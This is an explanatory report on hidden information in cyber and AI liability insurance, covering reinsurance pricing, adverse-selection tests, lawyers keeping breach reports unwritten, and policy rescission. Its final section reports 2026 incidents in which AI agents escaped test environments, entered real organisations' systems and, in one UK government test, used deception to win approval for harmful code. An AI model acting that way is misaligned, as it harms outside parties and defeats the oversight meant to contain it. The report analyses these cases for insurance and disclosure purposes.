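Suppose an insurer's cyber business has a 90% chance of making $20 million in a year and a 10% chance of losing $100 million, for an expected profit of $8 million. Doubling the business would raise the possible gain to $40 million and the possible loss to $200 million. If the customers are varied enough, the odds stay the same and the expected profit doubles to $16 million. If too many customers share the same weakness, the chance of a loss rises to 16%.

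The insurer knows whether its customers are varied (the good case), but outside reinsurers don't, and they think the bad case is three times as likely. They therefore assume a 14.5% chance of loss and charge $29 million to cover it. For an insurer with varied customers, the fair price is $20 million. The extra $9 million cuts its expected profit from expanding to $7 million, less than the $8 million it makes by staying small and reinsuring at a fair price. So it stays small, although it could safely have sold twice as much cover.

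This is Akerlof's problem again, now between the insurer and its reinsurer. An affiliate that can see the insurer's books would charge the fair $20 million, which is why capital inside the group is valuable and why taxing it matters. The model assumes that the insurer knows how risky its customers are. If policyholders conceal their incidents, the insurer knows less, and its information advantage over the reinsurer shrinks.

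*The barriers to sustainable risk transfer in the cyber-insurance market* (Skeoch and Ioannidis, 2024) reaches a similar result by simulating a market in which insurers and reinsurers hold different beliefs about future losses. When they don't share those beliefs, reinsurers take part less, premiums rise and capacity falls. Skeoch and Ioannidis want better data sharing and more capital from investors who can tolerate the risk. Their simulation shows how a shortage could arise, but not how much of the real shortage this mechanism explains.

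Reinsurers matter enough for such problems to spread. The NAIC report says that insurers passed on roughly 50–65% of global cyber premiums in 2022, and that five reinsurers hold about 62% of the market. If two of the five became more cautious, many insurers would have less cover to sell.

Eling and colleagues then tested whether heavy tails, uncertainty about the odds and hidden information each raise the price of reinsurance. They measured that price as the premiums an insurer pays to reinsurers divided by the losses the reinsurers take on.

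The measure of heavy tails was the share of an insurer's business that was cyber. In the liability line, which includes stand-alone policies, one extra percentage point of cyber was associated with a 41.5% higher reinsurance price. This figure can't isolate the effect of heavy tails, because insurers with more cyber business also have more uncertain losses and more information that reinsurers can't see.

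The study measured uncertainty by how often an insurer filed updates to its cyber products with regulators, treating frequent updates as a sign of expertise. Insurers that filed more updates had cheaper outside reinsurance for package policies but not for stand-alone ones. Even for package policies, the association disappeared once the study controlled for fixed differences between insurers.

The test of hidden information is the easiest to misread because nobody can directly observe what an insurer withholds from its reinsurer. Eling and colleagues instead looked for precautions a worried reinsurer would take, such as charging more after past losses and monitoring the insurer closely. They couldn't measure monitoring directly either, so they used the share of losses that the insurer passed on. In the liability line, the signs of monitoring and price control were stronger at insurers with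 more cyber business and more outside reinsurance.

They conclude that all three features limit the supply of cyber insurance, but the evidence is patchier, since neither type of policy showed all three effects. It also doesn't show whether hacked companies told their insurers. A reinsurer that suspects careless underwriting might watch an insurer closely even if every policyholder has been honest.

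### Do buyers of more cover have more losses?

A more direct test of adverse selection would check whether policyholders who buy more cover also have more losses. The economists Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié developed this standard approach.

A test for hidden information has to compare customers who look the same to the insurer. A researcher uses everything the insurer knows about each customer to predict how much cover it will buy and what claims it will have. If customers who bought more cover than predicted also tend to have more claims than predicted, the insurer has probably missed something that affects both.

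Suppose 1,000 firms gave identical answers on their applications. Half bought $5 million of cover and half bought $1 million. In the next year, 30 firms in the first group (6%) and 20 in the second (4%) made a claim. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, but with so few claims it could easily be luck. A researcher would need about 1,900 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

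A clear difference still wouldn't prove adverse selection, because moral hazard produces the same pattern. The firms with $5 million of cover might have become careless only after they bought it. To separate the two, a researcher needs something that changes how much cover firms have without changing which firms buy it, such as an employer or a law that assigns cover at random.

In cyber insurance, moral hazard may also increase the number of claims while reducing the cost of each one. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services*, a theoretical study, finds that insured firms usually do less to prevent a breach but more to contain it afterwards. A test that counts claims could therefore detect a problem that a test based on total losses misses.

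Cautious buyers can hide adverse selection. Suppose 500 firms bought more cover. Of these, 200 know their security is weak and have an 8% chance of a claim. The other 300 are cautious firms that also protect their computers well, so their chance is 3%. The expected number of claims from the whole group is 16 + 9 = 25. If another 500 firms bought less cover and each has a 5% chance of a claim, their expected number is also 25. A test that compares the two groups' claim rates would find no difference, although 200 firms bought more cover because of something the insurer couldn't see. With a few more cautious firms, the buyers of more cover would look safer than the buyers of less.

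Cohen and Siegelman reviewed studies of this kind and found the link between cover and risk in some insurance markets and groups of policies but not in others (*Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*, 2010). The result can depend on how cover is measured. Using data on Danish car insurance, Donnelly, Englund and Nielsen found a significant link when they measured cover relative to the premium, but none when they measured it in money (*The Importance of the Choice of Test*).

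No published test seems to have matched individual firms' cyber cover with their later claims. Biener and colleagues wrote in 2015 that there was "no empirical support for the adverse selection hypothesis", but this probably reflects a lack of tests more than evidence that adverse selection is absent. They still considered it a serious theoretical threat, and they cite some evidence that firms are more likely to buy cover after an attack. As with Jia and colleagues' survey of AI users, that may reflect fright rather than higher risk.

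The American regulators' data can't fill the gap because they give totals for each insurer, not records for each customer. They do show that stand-alone policies produced claims far more often than package policies in 2021, at roughly 5% compared with about 0.01% by Eling and colleagues' figures. But we can infer almost nothing from this difference about what buyers were hiding, because stand-alone policies cover more kinds of incident and insurers charge far more for them.

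A proper test would need one or more insurers to give researchers each customer's application, policy and claims over a few years. It would still miss any firms that insurers had refused to cover, and in other insurance markets Hendren found the most private knowledge among those whom insurers refuse to cover.

### How insurers set cyber premiums

Insurers' price formulas offer another way to look for hidden information. If the formulas barely distinguish between careful and careless firms, careful firms have a reason to leave the market.

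Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021), in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, extracted prices from documents that 26 insurers had filed in California. Most formulas start with a base rate for the customer's revenue and multiply it by a series of factors. In one example, a retailer with $50 million in revenue starts at $5,225 for $1 million of cover. Choosing to pay the first $25,000 of a loss itself multiplies the price by 0.95, and the factors for its industry and limit are both 1:

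$5,225 × 0.95 × 1 × 1 = $4,964

Revenue affects the premium most. Some insurers charge their largest customers 100 times as much as their smallest. Insurers often let the underwriter decide how much to adjust the premium for things like encryption, typically by multiplying it by a number between 0.75 and 1.25. A firm with the best possible score on one such factor would pay 40% less than a firm with the worst. Several factors together could make a larger difference, but only if the underwriter can tell which firm deserves which score.

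Insurers also disagreed on the basics. The base premium for cyber liability cover ranged from $1,196 to $21,084, although differences in what the policies covered may explain some of that. Woods and colleagues report that an earlier study of insurers' filings, by Sasha Romanosky and colleagues (2019), found no consensus on which industries were riskiest. An insurer can find out a customer's industry without seeing its incident log, so at least some of the disagreement came from not knowing what the available facts meant for losses.

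Crude pricing leaves plenty of room for adverse selection, but before the ransomware surge, cyber insurance prices were, if anything, falling. One insurer cut its rates by more than 40% after nine years and another cut them sharply in 2018, though a third raised its rates slightly. Woods and colleagues connect falling prices with new competitors, and mention that insurers may deliberately charge too little at first to collect claims data. This would explain both the low prices and the shock that followed.

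For the Dutch study *The Law & Economics of Cyber Insurance Contracts*, Nieuwesteeg, Visscher and de Waard collected policies from nine insurers for six small and medium-sized firms. The insurers seemed torn between offering attractive policies and protecting themselves against correlated losses. Their contracts required customers to take very few precautions. Insurers that feared being fooled by careless customers could have required more, so at that stage these insurers, too, probably cared more about market share.

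Nieuwesteeg and colleagues also discuss reverse adverse selection, in which an insurer knows more about a risk than its customer does and uses that knowledge to its own advantage.

### When a rival insurer knows more

People who work in cyber insurance often use "adverse selection" to mean something else. *Demystifying Adverse Selection in Cyber Insurance*, a memo by the cyber insurer At-Bay, defines it as the damage that competitors' actions do to an insurer's profits. This happens when a rival learns to identify the better customers first.

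In a hypothetical market, two insurers each cover 50 safe firms, with expected losses of $20,000 a year each, and 50 risky firms, with expected losses of $60,000 each. Neither insurer can tell the firms apart, so both charge every firm $50,000, which leaves an average of $10,000 per firm for expenses and profit. One insurer then develops a scan that identifies the safe firms. It offers them cover for $30,000 and charges risky firms $70,000. All 100 safe firms choose this insurer, and all 100 risky firms choose its rival, which now collects $5 million and expects to pay out $6 million.

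The losing insurer's good customers leave and its loss ratio rises, as would happen in an unravelling market. But the safe firms are better off, because they are still insured and pay 40% less. A cyber insurer that complains of adverse selection may therefore be describing a market that is getting better at sorting customers by risk.

At-Bay reports that in 2023 some insurers began charging more to customers that ran certain virtual private networks (VPNs) on their own premises. VPNs let staff reach a company's systems remotely. The insurers that first charged more had worked out that these VPNs predicted losses. Insurers that hadn't noticed the danger kept the old prices and had worse results. This could happen without customers hiding anything, since they may not have known that their VPN was a problem.

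At-Bay recommends constant research into new warning signs like this one, but better information doesn't guarantee lower losses. In the NAIC figures for 2024, At-Bay's loss ratio was 56%, compared with about 49% for the industry. A single year is weak evidence, especially for an insurer that had risen from 32nd to 7th in the American market in one year. An insurer growing that fast may be winning customers because it understands them better than its rivals do, or because it charges them too little.

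## Why records of cyber incidents do not reach insurers

A firm that wants cheaper cover has a reason to hide its incidents from insurers. But cyber insurers also lack good records of the attacks that customers do report. An insurer may pay for an investigation and never see a written account of how the attackers got in or what would have stopped them.

The best evidence on why these records do not reach insurers comes from 69 interviews that four researchers carried out between 2020 and 2022. They spoke to 28 lawyers, 20 specialists who investigate and contain attacks, 16 people in insurance and five others, including regulators. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) describes how insurers organise the response to an attack. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) looks more closely at the lawyers.

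### How lawyers came to direct the response

A policyholder that discovers an attack usually calls its insurer's hotline. The person who answers typically works for a law firm and recommends investigators from a list of those whose fees the insurer has agreed to pay. The law firm then often hires the investigators itself, on the victim's behalf. Woods and colleagues found that four law firms held 38% of the relationships with insurers, and that one of them worked with 80% of the insurers in their sample.

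Insurers had a good reason to put lawyers in charge. The first breaches that firms had to report publicly mostly involved personal data, and lawsuits and settlements were often among the largest costs. Insurers were paying those costs, so they wanted a lawyer involved from the start. They later did the same for ransomware, although fewer ransomware attacks lead to lawsuits.

The lawyers' main precaution is to avoid putting findings in writing. All 23 lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues asked said they didn't always encourage a final written report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One explained that plaintiffs will fight hard to get a report, so it is easier to tell them that there isn't one.

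When investigators do write a report, lawyers usually help to draft it. One lawyer's guidelines included "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing over wording for two or three days because the lawyers didn't want the report to call a particular server vulnerable. Several lawyers also kept recommendations out of reports, because if an investigator lists nine fixes and the firm makes only three, the next victim's lawyer can use the list to show which six it skipped.

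The interviews show that these practices exist and how they work but, as Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge, not how common they are. Even with a random sample of 23 lawyers, a finding of "about half" would be consistent with a true share of roughly 30% to 70%. This sample wasn't random, and the researchers didn't track how many people they invited. But they reached 70% of the law firms that worked with more than two insurers, so they probably didn't miss a large part of the business.

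The share of lawyers who forbid reports may understate the share of incidents that end without one, because the lawyers most opposed to reports tended to work for specialist firms that can handle thousands of incidents a year. If 12 of the 23 lawyers forbade reports and handled 500 incidents each, while the other 11 allowed them and handled 20 each, then 6,000 of the 6,220 incidents, or 96%, would end without a report. Two estimates suggest that the real figure could be that high. One investigator said that lawyers requested a formal report in less than 5% of cases, and one of the largest American cyber insurers saw a report in less than 5% of claims. But each estimate reflects a single company's experience.

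### The court rulings that lawyers worry about

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. One exception is attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice and can extend to consultants who help the lawyer give that advice. Another is work-product protection, which covers material that a lawyer or consultant prepares because of an expected lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so a firm can't hide the date of a breach by telling its lawyer about it.

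An investigator's report is awkward because the firm's lawyers and its engineers both need it. Courts often ask whether the firm would have ordered much the same report if it hadn't expected a lawsuit. Rulings described by Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) and Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* show how the answers have changed:

| Case | Did the court protect the material? | Main reason |
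|---|---|---|
| Target, 2015 | Yes | One team worked for the lawyers while another ran an ordinary investigation |
| Experian, 2017 | Yes | Outside lawyers ordered the report and received it first |
| Premera, 2017 | No | The investigators' work didn't change when lawyers took over |
| Capital One, 2020 | No | The investigators were already on retainer, and the bank would have wanted a similar report anyway |
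| Clark Hill, 2021 | No | There was no evidence that the supposed second investigation took place |
| Rutter's, 2021 | No | The company hired investigators before it knew whether a breach had occurred |
| McMenamins, 2023 | No | The report was the only real analysis of the attack and gave no legal advice |

The Capital One ruling seems to have changed behaviour the most. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that about 75% of his or her cases produced a written report before the ruling, and at most 25% did afterwards. In McMenamins, the court also refused to protect emails about the facts of the attack that the company's lawyers had copied to the investigators. The law firm Greenberg Traurig now suggests that companies assume privilege won't apply to their communications with investigators and save important updates for phone calls.

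These rulings make it hardest to protect the reports that insurers would find most useful. An underwriter wants to know which weakness let the attackers in and which control would have stopped them. A firm would want to know this even if nobody could sue, so a court is more likely to decide that the report was written for ordinary business purposes. Courts are also less likely to protect a report if it recommends fixes or has been widely circulated. Debevoise also warns that a firm may lose the privilege by sharing a protected report with its insurer.

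The law may be shifting back somewhat toward protecting internal investigations. In October 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, protected the files of an investigation at the energy company FirstEnergy. Wachtell Lipton (2025) explains that the company's lawyers had directed the investigation for a clear legal purpose, so it didn't matter that the results also informed business decisions. The court also reaffirmed that a company generally loses work-product protection only when it discloses material to an adversary, according to The Legal Intelligencer's *How ‘FirstEnergy’ Could Shape Privilege Battles in Post-Breach Litigation, Part 3* (2026). That would help a firm that wants to show its insurer a report, at least while the two aren't disputing a claim.

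But FirstEnergy was about bribery, and that article comes from lawyers who defend companies after breaches, so they have reason to read the ruling generously. Courts elsewhere can disagree. Law360's *Ticketmaster Can't Shield Breach Probe In Snowflake MDL* reports that, in litigation over a breach at the cloud company Snowflake, a Montana federal judge ordered Ticketmaster to turn over materials about its own investigation.

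### Why insurers settle for a phone call

Most insurers accept a call in which the victim's lawyer answers factual questions, though they could refuse to pay for an attack until they receive a written report. One insurance broker told researchers that lawyers sometimes show insurers slides but won't let them keep copies or take photographs. Insurers, one of whom called the process "a game of telephone", complained that what they heard on these calls was often wrong or too vague to improve their pricing.

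Insurers accept not receiving incident reports largely because they also pay when a policyholder is sued. Suppose a report would be worth $20,000 to an insurer through better pricing, but would add 2 percentage points to the chance of a $5 million settlement that the insurer has to cover. The report's expected cost is $100,000, so the insurer is better off without it.

Some insurers also fear losing customers to less demanding rivals, and some wouldn't know what to do with the reports. Underwriters want the reports more than claims staff do. After the ransomware surge of 2020, one company rebuilt its pricing model from an underwriter's own understanding "and not from real data".

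Part of the information gap is the insurers' own choice, because they can get more information when they insist on it. One foreign insurer refused to pay a claim until it saw the investigators' report, and the client handed it over. Another had drafted a policy that required customers to share everything their investigators wrote. *From Cyber Risk Transfer to Resilience* (Sauerwein, Zollner and colleagues) reports that some policies give the insurer a right to run its own confidential investigation.

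### When a claim costs more than it pays

An insurer learns even less about an attack if the insured firm never makes a claim. *Why IT Managers Don't Go for Cyber-Insurance Products* (Bandyopadhyay, Mookerjee and Rao, 2009) argues that not claiming can be sensible, because a claim involves outsiders such as adjusters, and the attack may become public. The firm then suffers a secondary loss, as its customers and investors conclude that its security is poor.

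This applies only to breaches that are still private and that reflect badly on the firm. If the public already knows, the damage is done. If a new virus has hit everyone, nobody blames one victim. For the remaining breaches, the firm will make a claim only if its direct loss is greater than:

r = d + p × y

Here *d* is the deductible (the part of each loss that the firm pays itself), *p* is the chance that a claim reveals the breach, and *y* is the cost to the firm if that happens.

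Suppose the deductible is $100,000, and filing a claim has a 20% chance of making the breach public, which would cost the firm $2 million. The expected secondary loss is $400,000, so the firm claims only for losses above $500,000. After a $300,000 loss, the insurer would pay $200,000, which is less than the firm expects to lose from the publicity.

The cover therefore looks overpriced to the firm. Suppose it has a 10% chance of such a breach each year, with a direct loss anywhere from zero to $1 million. An insurer that expects a claim for every loss above the deductible would charge $40,500 a year before expenses. But the firm won't file the smaller claims, so it expects to collect only $32,500 a year. It also expects to lose $20,000 a year from the publicity its claims bring, which leaves a net benefit of $12,500. Even if the insurer noticed the missing claims and cut the premium to $32,500,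 the firm would have to be very risk-averse to buy.

The insurer's claims data would also make attacks look rarer and more destructive than they are. Each year, 5% of such firms would file a claim instead of 9%, and the average loss behind a claim would be $750,000 instead of $550,000.

Unlike in adverse selection, the firms that leave are the ones with the most to lose from publicity, whether or not they are safe, and the customers who stay claim less than the insurer expected.

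The argument is a theoretical explanation of why American firms bought so little cyber insurance in 2008, when premiums came to about $450 million. Premiums have since passed $9 billion, so secondary losses can't be a decisive obstacle for most buyers. They also matter less where the law requires a firm to announce a breach anyway. A later version, *A model to analyze the challenge of using cyber insurance*, concludes that the decision to buy depends on the mix of breaches a firm faces. Still, the theory fits CISA's finding that insured firms may hesitate to file claims because of the damage to their reputation.

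### What happens to a firm that lies

A firm that has kept an attack secret may have to disclose it when it next applies for insurance. Sauerwein and colleagues reviewed 26 insurers' application forms and earlier research, and found that insurers commonly ask about past incidents and losses. A false answer can lead to rescission, in which the insurer cancels the policy as if it had never existed. According to Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, an insurer in Illinois, as in most states, can do this if the applicant meant to deceive it or if the false answer mattered to the risk. An honest mistake can therefore lead to rescission if it mattered to the risk.

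The best-known cyber case involved International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. In its 2022 application to the insurer Travelers, ICS said it used multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, for administrative access. Travelers sold it a policy starting in April, which Reed Smith (2022) puts at $1 million. ICS suffered a ransomware attack in May. According to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022), Travelers then found that ICS used multi-factor authentication only for its firewall, and sued in July to rescind the policy.

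On August 26 the two sides told the court that they had agreed to void the policy from the beginning, with no cover for any past or future claim, Insurance Journal reported. Each side paid its own costs. National Law Review dates the court's order to August 30. The case shows that an insurer can use the threat of rescission to avoid paying a claim within months. Because no judge had to decide who was right, it doesn't show how a court would have ruled if ICS had argued, for example, that it had misunderstood the question.

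The ICS case is also weak evidence about hidden incidents, because when ICS applied for insurance, it told Travelers about an earlier December 2020 ransomware attack. Its false statement was about its defences.

The threat of rescission deters firms from lying to insurers, but a firm can answer truthfully and still reveal little. Suppose attackers broke into a firm last year. If the firm denies the attack when the insurer asks about past ones, it risks losing its cover. If it admits the attack and the insurer doesn't ask how it happened, the insurer learns little. If the insurer asks for the investigators' report, the firm can truthfully say that it has none, provided its lawyers made sure that nobody wrote one. A duty to answer truthfully therefore helps insurers count incidents more than it helps them understand the causes.

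Insurers can close some of these gaps by asking better questions, but they have trouble checking the answers because they usually have no technical access to an applicant's systems. Travelers discovered the problem at ICS only because an attack led to an investigation. A firm that gives a false answer may never be caught if it has no incidents that year.

### What an AI developer would keep off paper

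The interviews didn't cover AI developers, but a developer that expects lawsuits has the same reason to avoid writing down what went wrong, and a higher premium could be the least serious consequence of disclosing it.

Suppose a developer buys $200 million of liability cover for $16 million a year, which is within the price range that Trout reports. If showing the insurer a bad incident record raised the premium by 25%, the developer would pay $4 million more a year. Suppose also that the record includes a memo proving that staff knew about a fault, and that the memo adds 5 percentage points to the chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit. That adds $50 million to the expected damages. Because the cover stops at $200 million, the insurer would bear $10 million of this and the developer $40 million. The developer therefore has a much stronger reason than the insurer to prefer that nobody writes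 the memo.

AI developers should have better records of what happened than most victims of hacking, because their systems automatically log much of what an agent does, and legal privilege doesn't protect facts. The analysis is more likely to be missing, such as the root cause, the staff's estimate of the harm, and the fixes they considered and rejected. Without it, an insurer with millions of lines of logs might still struggle to price the risk.

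It is harder to predict whether developers will record near misses. One lawyer who spoke to Schwarcz and colleagues ordered a full report only when nobody had been affected, because then there was no risk of anyone seeing it. By that reasoning, a developer should be willing to write up a near miss, since it harmed nobody. But if the same fault later causes an accident, the write-up is evidence that the developer knew about it. A careful lawyer might therefore advise against recording the near misses whose faults are most likely to cause accidents, which are the ones an insurer most needs to know about.

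Fear of lawsuits can keep even careful developers quiet, which stops the unravelling that would otherwise lead developers to disclose. Adverse selection is still possible, because a developer that keeps quiet for fear of lawsuits can use what it knows when deciding how much cover to buy. The motive for withholding records mainly affects which remedy would work. A discount for sharing records might win over a developer worried about its premium, but a discount of $4 million a year won't persuade one that fears losing an extra $40 million in court.

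### How to tell the two motives apart

Some lawyers told researchers that they withheld documents partly because an insurer could use them to deny a claim or raise the premium. But lawyers also restrict what they tell auditors and sometimes the victim's own IT staff, neither of whom set premiums. This suggests that their main concern is lawsuits, or at least something other than price.

The lawyers' own interests may be a third motive. Most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and few of the lawsuits that are filed reach the stage where plaintiffs can demand documents. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that the specialist law firms may focus on secrecy partly to protect their business, since secrecy is a main reason for putting a lawyer in charge.

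It is hard to tell whether firms withhold incident records because they fear lawsuits or because they fear how their insurer will respond. Firms produced fewer written reports after the Capital One ruling changed what plaintiffs could obtain, which suggests they feared lawsuits. But the ransomware surge was pushing up premiums at about the same time, so firms also had more reason to worry about price. One insurer tried talking to customers after paying their claims, when they no longer had to fear a refusal, but customers and their lawyers often still said little. Either motive could explain this, because a customer could still be sued and the insurer sometimes declined to renew a policy after these talks.

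The Sixth Circuit's FirstEnergy rulings allow a cleaner test, because they bind federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, while cyber insurance prices have been falling across the country. If fear of lawsuits keeps reports from insurers, firms in those four states should now be writing and sharing more reports than similar firms elsewhere. If firms worry mainly about their premiums, the two groups should differ little. Insurers could check this in their own claims files, though the comparison would be less clear for large firms that expect lawsuits in several states.

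A legislature could create a similar test for AI developers by barring plaintiffs from using incident analyses that a developer gives its insurer in confidence, while leaving the insurer free to raise the premium. Developers that withheld analyses for fear of lawsuits would then have much less reason to do so. If they still refused, fear of a higher premium would be a more likely explanation, although they might also worry about leaks to rivals. An insurer could run the opposite test without a new law by fixing a developer's premium for three years and asking for the same analyses. A developer that cared only about its premium would have little to lose by sharing them until renewal approached.

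## Do AI developers know more about their risk than insurers could?

A developer can't exploit its insurer's ignorance of an incident unless the developer has noticed the incident. In 2026, two AI companies and a British government body published cases in which AI agents took harmful actions that nobody had authorised. Developers sometimes knew about these cases before outsiders did, but in several cases they found out months later.

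The disclosures began on July 21, when OpenAI announced that models it was testing had escaped a sealed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The table shows the main cases that became public afterwards.

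| Case | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | Whom they told | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Unclear | OpenAI, date unclear | European Commission, date undisclosed | By September 7 |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | OpenAI, date unclear | Australian government, September 10 | September 24 |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic, July 23–24 | The organisations and a testing partner, July 27 | July 30 |
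| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 does the same | January | Anthropic, August | Affected parties, by September 9 | September 9 |
| Agents target real people during a UK government test | July 25–28 | The testers, July 28 | GitHub and other affected parties, before publication | August 4 |

### What OpenAI knew and outsiders didn't

The German wiki is the clearest case of a developer knowing more than outsiders. After a press report exposed it, OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that it had considered the case "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared". So OpenAI had known about the wiki and hadn't thought it needed a separate announcement. It added that AI companies have no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that doesn't look like an ordinary security breach. That is true, but without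 a standard a company can also make reporting choices that suit it.

At least one regulator knew too. Fortune (2026) reports that the European Commission had received an incident report about the wiki but wouldn't say when. Fortune also cites Pat Ryan, a US congressman, as saying that he and a colleague asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that OpenAI refused to answer. An insurer asking the same question would have had more leverage, because it could have declined to sell cover, and a false answer might have let it cancel the policy later.

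On October 6, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would disclose more cases, none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). Ten days later OpenAI published four, which brought its total to 19, most of them from May or June. It rated two of the four "critical" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). If these were the cases Altman meant, OpenAI had details for at least ten days that no insurer could read, although he had already said publicly that the cases existed and roughly how severe they were.

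The Medicare breach is harder to classify. An OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for Medicare statistics on June 18, and OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, 84 days later (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). The public found out two weeks after that, when the prime minister complained about the delay (Fortune, *'Expressed my disappointment'*, 2026). OpenAI said its model had reached aggregate data and file names but no patient records (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*, 2026).

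If OpenAI noticed the breach in June, then for more than three months it knew something that insurers didn't. But it may have found the breach much later, in the review of agent activity that it started after the Hugging Face attack. In that case, for most of the summer it knew no more about the breach than the Australian government did. People outside OpenAI can't tell whether it discovered the breach late or disclosed it late. In ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, OpenAI said that the review was still under way and that it was prioritizing cases by the type and severity of their impact on third parties.

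### Incidents that nobody had noticed

Anthropic took months to discover three incidents in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems during testing. The earliest incidents dated from April. After OpenAI's July announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. It began on July 23 and had found the three incidents by the next day. The tests were supposed to be sealed off, but Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about internet access. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

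That search missed some of the records. In August, while assembling material for outside reviewers, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did). Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and the search found no other case as severe as the four.

If Anthropic had bought a policy in June, it couldn't have used these incidents to decide how much cover it wanted, because it didn't know about them. A law requiring it to disclose every known incident wouldn't have revealed them to its insurer. Shared ignorance like this can make insurance expensive, but it doesn't drive out safer buyers.

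Still, Anthropic held the records and needed only about a day to find the first three incidents, while its insurer couldn't have searched at all. A less scrupulous developer could put off the search until it had bought cover, so that it could truthfully tell the insurer it knew of no incidents. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this. It stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it began the review and published within a week of finding the incidents. But an insurer that only asks what a developer knows gives it a reason not to look, so it would be better to make a search of the logs a condition of cover.

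Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had been told they were in a simulation and seemed to believe it. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. An insurer relying on the July account might have thought better-isolated tests would remove most of the risk. After September, it would also have to consider whether the models might behave this way elsewhere. Anthropic says its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe.

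A developer can have every log and still not know much about its future losses. If Anthropic had honestly filled in an application form on July 30, it would have given the insurer the wrong cause and believed it was right.

### When an outside tester knows first

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, learned of one incident before the developers did. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise it ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used deception to win approval for it. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

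Adverse selection requires a buyer who knows more than the seller. In this case, the developer knew less than an outsider for a time. The model's conduct began on July 25, during runs by AISI, a government tester. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of July 28 and shut down all the runs within about an hour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the public report to August 4. For part of that week, AISI knew more than Anthropic about how Anthropic's model behaved.

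AISI's counts also show how well a test can distinguish between developers. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). A gap that wide would appear by chance only about one time in 50 if the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so much of the count comes from one episode that spread. An insurer could reasonably treat the count as a warning about Mythos 5, but not as a failure rate.

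The conditions were also unusual. AISI had switched off the developers' safety filters and deliberately allowed internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible within the rules. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

AISI could run this test because the developers trust it with access that they don't give ordinary customers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has negotiated similar access with Anthropic. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's staff may also share confidential information with METR. Fortune (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, METR and the research group Redwood Research published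 a 91-page analysis on the same day that OpenAI released its 37-page account.

These reviews suggest that much of a developer's information advantage over its insurer comes from access to records, which an insurer could negotiate for. An insurer probably can't read 481 million transcripts for every policy, but it could pay a specialist to search them, or it could ask to see METR's findings.

### How much is still private?

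Outsiders know about most of these cases because the developers published them, so it would be unfair to describe the companies simply as hiding their incidents. Anthropic also told two organisations about break-ins that those organisations had missed. According to Fortune, no American law required OpenAI to disclose incidents like these.

OpenAI's July announcement led Anthropic to discover incidents of its own that neither company had known about. Insurance models leave out this effect of disclosure. In those models, a buyer who discloses a record only gives the insurer information that the buyer already has.

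Yet a list of published cases doesn't show how many others exist. For Anthropic, a rough estimate is possible. Its July search found three incidents, and a much wider search found those three and one more. If the two searches were independent, the estimated total would be 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, all of them already found. But both searches looked for signs that a model had reached the internet, so both could have missed the same incident. The wider search also doesn't show how many less severe cases there were.

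Even this much is difficult for OpenAI. In its statement about the wiki, the company said it was still notifying people its models had affected in less significant ways.

Published accounts can also be incomplete. In July, Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and said it couldn't yet release others because it had to protect the organisations involved. That is a good reason, but it leaves outsiders relying on Anthropic's summary of the rest, which changed within six weeks.

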